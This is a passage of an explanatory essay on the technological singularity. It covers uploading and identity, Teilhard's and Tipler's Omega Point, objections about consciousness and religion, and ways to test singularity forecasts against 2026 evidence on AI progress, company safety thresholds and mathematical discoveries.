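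He is less sure about identity. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs the copy on a computer. The biological Dave still has his house and his friends, so the digital one seems to be somebody else. It is hard to see why killing the biological Dave would turn the digital one into him. But suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Nobody could say in which month he died, which suggests that he survives. If so, he might also survive if the surgeons replaced the whole brain in an hour, or all at once.

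Chalmers leans towards thinking that people can survive uploading, but would hesitate to use any method that destroyed his brain all at once. Other philosophers are divided over a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies.

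No experiment on an upload could settle the dispute, because the digital Dave would remember Dave's childhood and insist that he was Dave whichever view was correct. Even if engineers met a deadline for building a machine that talks exactly like Dave, they would not have shown that patternism is true.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard, the Jesuit palaeontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but his superiors would not let him publish it, and it appeared only after his death in 1955. He believed that all matter has an inner side, a trace of consciousness that grows as matter becomes more complex, from atoms to cells to animals to people. Because the earth is a globe, a growing population cannot spread out forever, and people come into ever closer contact. Their thoughts form what he called the noosphere, a layer of mind around the planet. He expected the noosphere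 to converge on an "Omega Point", where minds unite without ceasing to be individuals. He believed that Omega, which he identified with Christ, already exists and draws evolution towards itself.

Like Kurzweil's scheme, Teilhard's theory has stages of growing complexity and a final union of minds. Fisher and Severini, drawing on the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, mention strong similarities between Teilhard and later believers in the singularity, and possibly a direct historical link. But Teilhard's theory doesn't need machines more intelligent than people, and he gave no date by which it could be proved wrong. Biologists can measure how complex a nervous system is, but no instrument could detect the inner side of an atom, because Teilhard defined it as what cannot be seen from outside.

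### Tipler's argument from physics

Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point" for the physical singularity in which a collapsing universe would end. He told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that he got the idea from Freeman Dyson's 1979 paper on how life might last forever in a universe that never stops expanding. Tipler wondered whether life could also survive forever in one that collapses. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, Tipler (2012) claimed that the known laws of physics make the technological singularity inevitable as well.

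Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, sets out most of the argument, and Chalmers summarises the later version:

1. Quantum mechanics is "unitary". The complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, so information never disappears.
2. Black holes slowly evaporate, and one that evaporated completely would destroy information. The universe must therefore end before any of them does, by ceasing to expand and collapsing.
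3. If there were event horizons near the end, the entropy of the universe would have to fall to zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there can be no horizons, and the universe must be closed, meaning finite but without an edge.
4. A collapse without horizons is extremely improbable unless intelligent life steers it.
5. Carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end, so there must be artificial intelligence.

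Life near the end would draw unlimited energy from the collapse and could fit infinitely many experiences into the finite time remaining.

The second step is the most doubtful. It relies on Stephen Hawking's argument that black hole evaporation destroys information, which Hawking gave up in 2004. Most physicists who work on the problem now expect the information to come out in the radiation, and since 2019 calculations in simplified models have supported them. If they are right, black holes can evaporate completely and the universe doesn't have to end. Tipler replies that his is the only solution that doesn't require new laws of physics.

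Tipler's claim that no black hole can evaporate completely could also be tested directly, since a telescope that recorded a black hole's last flash would refute it. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), which also connects the information problem with the lifetime of the universe, gives a mass of about 5 × 10^14 grams, or 500 million tonnes, for a black hole that would take 13.8 billion years, the present age of the universe, to evaporate. Any lighter black holes that formed just after the Big Bang would already be gone. Nobody has found a black hole that formed then.

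In his 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler predicted that the universe would accelerate while it was contracting. Four years later, astronomers discovered that its expansion is accelerating. He told Horgan that his prediction was "the worst mistake of my life". In 2007 he accepted that his theory would be false if the acceleration went on forever, and proposed a way for it to stop. He attributes the acceleration to the universe's excess of matter over antimatter, and predicts that future civilisations will stop it by annihilating matter for energy. They would have to do this everywhere, including in regions unreachable from Earth, so he concludes that other intelligent species must exist there. His proposal depends on an explanation of the excess matter's origin that, he acknowledges, most cosmologists reject.

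Recent measurements have made a collapse less far-fetched. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies, has found signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is weakening. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits the data with a model in which the universe eventually stops expanding and ends in a "big crunch". *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) uses a different model and finds a 93.8% probability that the model's conditions for a collapse hold. That figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and the best fit to the data is a universe that does not collapse. When Gialamas and his colleagues left 194 nearby supernovae out of an analysis using the instrument's first year of data, most of the evidence for weakening disappeared.

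Even if the universe collapses, that would support only part of Tipler's argument, because in both of these models dark energy changes without anyone having to annihilate matter or steer anything.

Chalmers doesn't assess the physics in Tipler's argument, but he doubts its last steps. Life that was neither artificial nor carbon-based might steer the universe, and so might machines no more intelligent than people. Tipler could answer that, on his theory, knowledge must grow to infinity as the universe nears its end. But that end would be billions of years away, so the argument gives no reason to expect superintelligence this century. Tipler told Horgan that human-level AI would appear by 2030, but this is a separate forecast that could fail without affecting his cosmology. A physicist could also object that if a set of assumptions implies that computers must one day steer the whole universe,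 it may be more reasonable to doubt one of the assumptions than to accept the conclusion.

### Does the argument need consciousness?

Vinge's first route to the singularity was a computer that is both "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. The word "awake" suggests consciousness, but his arguments don't rely on consciousness. A machine with no inner life could still give an army an advantage, and its plans would be just as hard for people to predict.

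Chalmers explicitly separates his argument from questions about consciousness by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, meaning what a system does or would do. Machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they felt anything. Chalmers is well known for arguing that a complete physical description of a brain would not tell anyone what its experiences are like. The critic Daniel Dennett read Chalmers's paper on the singularity as really being about that argument, but Chalmers replied that his views on consciousness play only a marginal role in the paper.

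John Searle made the best-known objection to conscious machines in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble answers that a native speaker might have written, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If he was right, an upload that consisted only of a running program would have no mind, and the universe would not become conscious however many computers filled it. Good's argument would be unaffected, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. If people asked the room to design a better computer chip, they could build and use it.

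In 2014, Searle drew the stronger conclusion that computers would not rise up against people, because they have no real desires. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having desires in his sense.

The physicist Roger Penrose's objection is more serious for the singularity because it is about what computers can do. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they cannot merely be following rules of this kind. He suggests that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can imitate. Critics answer that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules as complicated as those a brain might follow.

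If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer can match every human ability, and a simulated brain would not work properly. Forecasts of human-level AI on such computers would be false. Good's argument could still hold. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might build machines that use the same processes. Or a computer might become better than people at designing computers without the mathematical insight that Penrose has in mind.

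Kurzweil gives a weaker reply in a passage reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. He says that if the brain uses quantum computing, machines can use it too. But an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, though very slowly, and Penrose's argument requires a process that no computer can imitate at any speed.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord uses a related argument to conclude that AI can never reach superintelligence. Mathematicians sort computing machines into classes according to which problems they could solve given unlimited time, and a machine cannot create one of a higher class just by running a program. Chalmers replies that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without belonging to a higher one.

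### Is belief in the singularity religious?

In 2012 Bringsjord and two colleagues called believers in the singularity fideists, people who believe something on faith. They compared the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, since both are momentous events, distant in time, that believers have not seen. They thought a rational person would believe in such an event only if there were a strong argument or good evidence for it, and they found neither. For example, they argued that Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not certain because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

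Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. People who plan for the future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of those involved had a little faith, because without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but would also miss or delay many innovations. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a forum discussion, one commenter objected more simply that Bringsjord and his colleagues admit there are arguments for the singularity and set out to refute them. Someone who believes something because of a bad argument is mistaken, but is not a fideist. The label fits people who would go on believing in the singularity whatever the evidence, more than it fits someone who thinks it 40% likely and would change that figure if the evidence changed.

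Scholars of religion have been more interested in where the belief comes from. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the hope of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson describe how the popular science of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec borrows its structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation, in which believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a new one where they will have perfected bodies. Geraci adds that other approaches to AI are common in Japan, which suggests that people don't have to think about the technology this way.

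O'Gieblyn grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost her faith, and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's work. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes finding in it the promises she had given up, including resurrection and eternal life.

Some believers in the singularity use openly religious language. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), Tipler promises a second life to everyone who has ever lived and adapts St Paul: "If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?" Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

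The similarity has limits. Geraci and Robinson cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who found that advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christianity promises. But some religious people see no conflict. Cannon (2011) agrees in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* with an earlier writer that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views.

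A claim can resemble a religious one and still be true, whatever its supporters and critics think of religion. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. Most astronomers accepted it after 1965, when two radio engineers found the faint radiation that an early hot universe should have left behind.

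The charge does give readers a reason for caution. People want to escape death, so they may accept weak evidence that they can. This concern applies to Kurzweil on uploading and Tipler on resurrection, but much less to Good, whose machine might make people redundant.

### What remains without the metaphysics

One way to tell whether a version of the singularity is a prediction or a metaphysical claim is to remove all its claims about the nature of mind or the purpose of the universe and check whether any dated claims remain.

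| Author | Claim about mind or the cosmos | What remains | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None needed | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 |
| Vinge | The machines may be "awake" | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | People are patterns, and the universe is destined to wake up | Human-level machines, then machine intelligence a billion times greater than all human intelligence | 2029 and 2045 |
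| Chalmers | None needed | Superintelligence, absent defeaters | Within centuries |
| Teilhard | Matter has an inner side, and Omega draws it onward | People become more closely connected | None |
| Tipler | Life must survive to the end of time | Human-level AI, and a universe that collapses | 2030 for the AI, none for the collapse |

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 don't depend on his sixth epoch, in which the universe "wakes up". Someone who thought the universe had no purpose could have made the same forecasts from the same graphs of computing power. If machines reach human-level intelligence in 2029, his forecast about them will have been right, but his claim about the destiny of the universe will be no better supported than before.

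Almost nothing remains of Teilhard's version without its claims about mind and the cosmos. Anyone can observe that people are becoming more closely connected, but he didn't say how connected they would have to be by any given year.

Tipler's forecast for 2030 doesn't follow from his physics, so neither can confirm the other. His physics predicts that the universe will stop expanding. Astronomers can test this indirectly, long before any collapse could begin, by measuring whether dark energy is weakening.

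## What would show that a singularity has or has not happened?

A forecast of the singularity is testable only if it states a variable, a level, a comparison group and a date. The variable is the quantity to measure, and the level is how high it has to rise. The comparison group is the people the machines have to outperform, and an average adult is much easier to outperform than a team of specialists with their own AI tools. Without a date, the forecast could never be proved wrong, because the singularity could still happen later.

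Unlike most claims about the singularity, a forecast Kurzweil made in 2002 can be tested. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each hold two-hour typed interviews with the machine and with three people. The machine passes if at least two judges take it for a human and it ranks at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

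People can agree on what would count as a singularity and still disagree on whether it has happened, as two South African experts do in van Rooyen's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026).

### The dated forecasts

| Forecast | Variable and level | Comparison group | Date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | Any person, however clever | By the end of the twentieth century | Passed unfulfilled |
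| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, with no level given | People in general | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level intelligence, shown by passing the Turing test | Ordinary people | 2029 | Open, and restated in 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Intelligence a billion times greater | All human intelligence | 2045 | Open; date restated in 2024 with a different level |

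Good's forecast failed, but he had given it only better-than-even odds, and one miss doesn't show that those odds were unreasonable.

Vinge's essay opens with an earlier deadline than those in the table, predicting that within thirty years people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. Those thirty years ended in 2023, and it is hard to say whether the prediction came true, because nobody can observe the means to do something until someone does it. The outcome of his 2030 prediction could also be disputed, because his standard for superhuman intelligence was much stricter in 2007 than in 1993.

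In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his dates but changed his forecast for 2045, by which time he now expects people who merge with machines to have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold. Engineers can count calculations per second, but Kurzweil doesn't explain in either version of the forecast how anyone would measure a millionfold or billionfold increase in intelligence. His 2029 forecast is therefore more useful, and the bet with Kapor makes it even more precise.

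### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge also named three signs that the singularity was on its way, which people could watch for before any superhuman machine existed. In his 1998 replies, he imagined analysts in 2050 having to explain why the singularity never came, and guessed that most would say "it was obvious all along". Writing down the signs in advance guards against that kind of hindsight.

**Lasting technological unemployment.** Vinge meant that people would lose work to machines and not find other work, so a shift of jobs between sectors would not count. The evidence up to 2025 was mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen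 similarly. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption across the American labour market as a whole. Neither study shows lasting unemployment, and both came before the much more capable systems of 2026. This symptom is unconfirmed, and would probably stay so for a while even if it had begun, because it takes years to tell whether unemployment is lasting.

Vinge expected the best research groups to stop suffering "crippling shortages" of scientists and engineers, and this has partly happened. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. No university could have hired 10,000 mathematicians for one problem, but such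 a project is now limited mostly by money. In security research, Anthropic said that engineers with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find flaws overnight and woke up to a complete, working attack.

Research on AI itself is further from this point. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each, a sign of a severe shortage of skilled people. AI has since taken over more of the work, but people still direct much of it.

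Vinge said he would bet against the singularity if engineers kept building large software by deterministic methods, in which they specify each step, but he thought it was probably coming if they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. In 2012, within that period, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most AI researchers soon adopted neural networks.

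Vinge was right about this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that developers of modern AI mainly train a system to predict a very large body of data, rather than design its abilities one by one. Most of their other techniques harness the intelligence that this training produces. Pachocki calls the process simpler and less interpretable than ordinary software design. The systems are also usually non-deterministic, because they choose their words partly at random.

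This symptom is Vinge's clearest success, but it is the weakest evidence about whether machines will become superhuman, since animals are biological and non-deterministic and most of them are not very intelligent. Vinge offered it as a clue to where things were heading, not as a sign that the singularity had arrived.

Vinge also described what it would look like if the singularity failed to happen. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware doubled in power every two years, software would improve by a fixed amount every two years, without accelerating. Vinge admitted that he had not said how to measure software performance. In his 2005 talk, he added some observable symptoms, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware not keeping up with supply. Large projects still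 fail, but demand for AI chips has been enormous, so the second symptom is plainly absent.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus devised tests that don't require measuring intelligence. In a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he used the term to mean a sharp acceleration of economic growth caused by improvements in computing and AI. Whether growth accelerates in this way depends on how easily computing can replace other things, both in what people buy and in how firms produce.

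If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much of it, computing takes a larger share of their spending, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes the most important part. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on things that improve slowly, such as nursing and haircuts. Similarly, if machines can replace workers easily enough in production, the owners of machines should receive a growing share of national income, and growth should speed up as firms add more machines.

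Nordhaus turned this reasoning into seven tests and applied them mainly to American data. Five went against the singularity, and two were in its favour because capital's share of income was rising and so was information technology's share of capital. He calculated that even if these two trends continued, they would take about a century to reach the levels his theory required. He published a revised version in 2021 and again concluded that the singularity was not near.

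His data come from before the present generation of AI, so they can't show whether the conclusion still holds. His tests are still good for anyone who uses "singularity" to mean accelerating growth, because statistical offices publish most of the figures whatever happens to AI. But the figures would change only after firms had put the technology to use, and they wouldn't reveal a superintelligence that arrived slowly and left the growth rate unchanged.

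### The thresholds that companies set

AI companies now include capability thresholds in their safety policies, including thresholds for AI that does AI research. They might want a research threshold because the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to a statement that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces on his website.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The upper one, "Critical", is for fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024",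 if that pace lasts for several months.

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of one generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. So AI would cross the threshold if it kept producing gains of that size about every four weeks. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

This is close to a testable version of recursive self-improvement. The threshold is crossed when a generation takes one fifth of the time it took OpenAI in 2024. It needs no date because it serves as an alarm rather than a forecast. The weak point is the word "generation". *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026, or about one every twelve days. The four offered different trade-offs between speed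 and depth, and nobody would call each a new generation. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold, or to boast of having crossed it, could argue about how large a step has to be.

Google has a similar policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research among the four kinds of risk the policy covers. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches one threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches another when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

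### Is AI progress getting faster?

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models in November 2026, expressed as perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The figures cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. By release date, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity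 had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

The sevenfold figure bears on the singularity as accelerating change, but it doesn't show why the change occurred. The obvious explanation is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there is another good one. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and also use computing power that was already available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Part of the sevenfold figure therefore reflects how slow the earlier period was.

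The shape of the curve might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into the pieces a model predicts. Predicting longer pieces is harder at each step, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Mowshowitz doubts that the change explains the curve, and it would be odd for a change made in 2024 to produce a break in 2026.

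A larger problem is that loss covers only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Models with similar loss can therefore differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149.

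Measures of what finished models can do show less of a break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's perplexity departs from its earlier trend while two capability indexes do not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. A model could then predict text much better than its predecessor without making equally good use of extra time to think.

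The indexes show acceleration at other times, though not all of them agree. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, tested four measures and found that three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions for which recent training has not prepared them. In May 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that two versions of one index disagreed about Anthropic's Mythos model. Outsiders estimated that Mythos was on the existing trend on Epoch's version, but on Anthropic's own version it represented about six months of progress in two months.

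As with Elo ratings, the choice of scale matters here, because a trend that is steady in index points could accelerate on another scale.

### One speed-up or many?

Even a real break in a trend is only weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Suppose yearly progress has been 1, 1, 1 and then becomes 2. It may stay at 2 because of a single improvement in method, or it may go on to 4 and 8 because each improvement helps produce the next. Only the second case is the feedback loop that Good described, and nobody can tell from the first jump alone which of the two is happening.

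A late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that AI progress seems to have sped up in single jumps. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help with programming, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If reasoning models and agents had each doubled the speed of the whole industry, progress should have become four times as fast. Instead, each company seems to have had one doubling, and Anthropic may have had the same one later.

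The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits, and they don't rule out a feedback loop that has only just begun. A second doubling at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would be much better evidence of such a loop than another year at the present speed.

### What Google DeepMind found

Google DeepMind looked for the feedback loop more directly. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but that humans remain involved.

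*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports some of the evidence. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and its own greater investment.

The words "end-to-end" matter because of the bottlenecks that Thorstad described. If programming took a quarter of researchers' time, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole process by only a third. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between output and progress. The company reports that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarize an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents have made individual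 researchers more than twice as productive. Neither figure measures how fast models improve, which we would need to know to judge whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they appeared, as Faisal reports. He didn't claim that the process runs without people. His account is hard to reconcile with the October finding, but both could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each model while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged, or the pace might have changed since October. The October report is the better evidence for now, because it examined whether the pace itself had changed, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining a success. A later report using the same index could settle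 the matter.

Google had not reached recursive self-improvement in October under Conitzer's strict definition. Whether it had under the looser definition, which requires only a speed-up, depends on how large a speed-up counts as significant.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics has accelerated more than any other branch of science. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. That rate is about sixteen times the previous record of four in a full year.

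The count of solved problems is good evidence that AI has passed a threshold in mathematics. It can't show an intelligence explosion, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't make the next model better. It also doesn't show that machines excel at every part of mathematics. Klainerman argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, and that solving problems is a different skill. For example, Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. A count of solved problems would include Abel's proof but leave out most of Galois's contribution.

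This is a fair criticism of the measure, but Klainerman goes further and expects people to remain responsible for major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future, though he gives no date. He says the situation would change if a system sustained its own improvement without human help, using only computing resources, power and data. People could observe that if it happened.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares mathematics with other fields up to August. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and they warn that mistakes probably remain.

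| Field | Measure | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws disclosed in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security | Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers a month on the main preprint server | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Optimisation | Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No acceleration |
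| Optimisation | Best proved exponent for multiplying large matrices | 2.371339, set in 2024 | No change |

These figures can mislead, because more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and many of the extra security flaws were minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. METR's count of mathematical results is also out of date. In August, METR found that AI had helped to solve only three problems from five famous lists that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

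The results on optimisation matter most for Good's argument, because making algorithms more efficient is one way for AI to improve AI. One of METR's seven series follows a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The time needed has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but only five of the improvements are credited to AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the total. METR found this puzzling because AI companies had announced so many successes. It suggests that the companies may be keeping such discoveries secret. If so, the start of an intelligence explosion could be missing from public records, and outsiders would have to rely on reports like Google's.

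### Why "the" threshold is hard to date

Machines have passed people at different abilities at different times. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. If passing people at one ability is enough, machines crossed the threshold decades ago. If they must pass people at every ability, as Good's definition requires, they will cross it only when they pass people at the last one, which may be an ability nobody cares about much. If the threshold is an average across abilities, the date falls somewhere in between and depends on which abilities are included and how much each counts.

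Surpassing people and no longer benefiting from their help are also separate thresholds, and chess programs reached them years apart. Eight years after the chess champion's defeat, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Chess programs could by then beat almost anyone, but people who knew when to overrule them could still improve the result. That advantage later disappeared as the programs improved.

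Mathematics may now be an intermediate case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's Claude model. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody had managed the proof in 167 years without AI, so the work was superhuman in an obvious sense, even though a person steered it. Someone who dates the threshold by results could therefore choose that month, but the proof would not meet a test that requires AI to work independently.

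The same ambiguity affects AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports on a workshop of specialists and describes two readings of the growing use of AI in the leading companies. Some observers expect it to lead to full automation and a rapid acceleration that people may not be able to control. Others see an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. Both groups accept that AI does more of the work every year, but they disagree about whether the work left to people will shrink to nothing or remain a bottleneck.

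Vinge said in his 2005 talk that if the transition took years, people might dispute exactly when it began and ended. Forecasting separate dates for specific events avoids part of this problem. The events could be the first month in which AI speeds up a company's research fivefold, the first important theorem that AI chooses and proves without guidance, and the first year in which most people who lose their jobs to machines can't find other work. Each forecast could be wrong independently of the others. The events might also happen decades apart, in which case none of their dates would be the date of the singularity.

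## How has the term been used in public debate?

For its first twenty years, the term "the singularity" circulated mostly among science-fiction readers and a few technology enthusiasts. Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass audience in 2005, researchers largely stopped using it over the following decade, and the heads of AI companies revived it in 2025.

### From science fiction to the Extropians

Quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction show that the term's meaning began to shift soon after Vinge's 1983 piece in *Omni*. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", a character describes the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". This definition leaves out superhuman minds, which Vinge considered essential. In Ken MacLeod's 1996 novel *The Stone Canal*, a character expects people to control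 the singularity one day, as they learned to control fire. This expectation is hard to reconcile with Vinge's idea of the singularity as an opaque wall.

Writers have mocked the term for almost as long as it has been in use. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* joked about an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the singularity and think it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. A character in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase that *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* quotes in its entry on the theme.

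The Extropians took the idea more seriously, and some wanted to act on it. In 1991 one of them, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky, who had joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager, narrowed the word in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to people who think the singularity is possible and desirable and who work to bring it about. He also insisted that the event was secular, not mystical.

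In the same year, Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to make the singularity happen sooner. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and turned to the problem of making AI safe. He now campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence.

### Kurzweil's best-seller and its critics

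*The Singularity Is Near* made the term famous. In it, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of technological change "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This is the accelerating-change meaning. The definition doesn't specify a measurable level of change, although Kurzweil gave dates elsewhere in the book. He also broadened "singularitarian" to mean anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life, which can include people who campaign against it.

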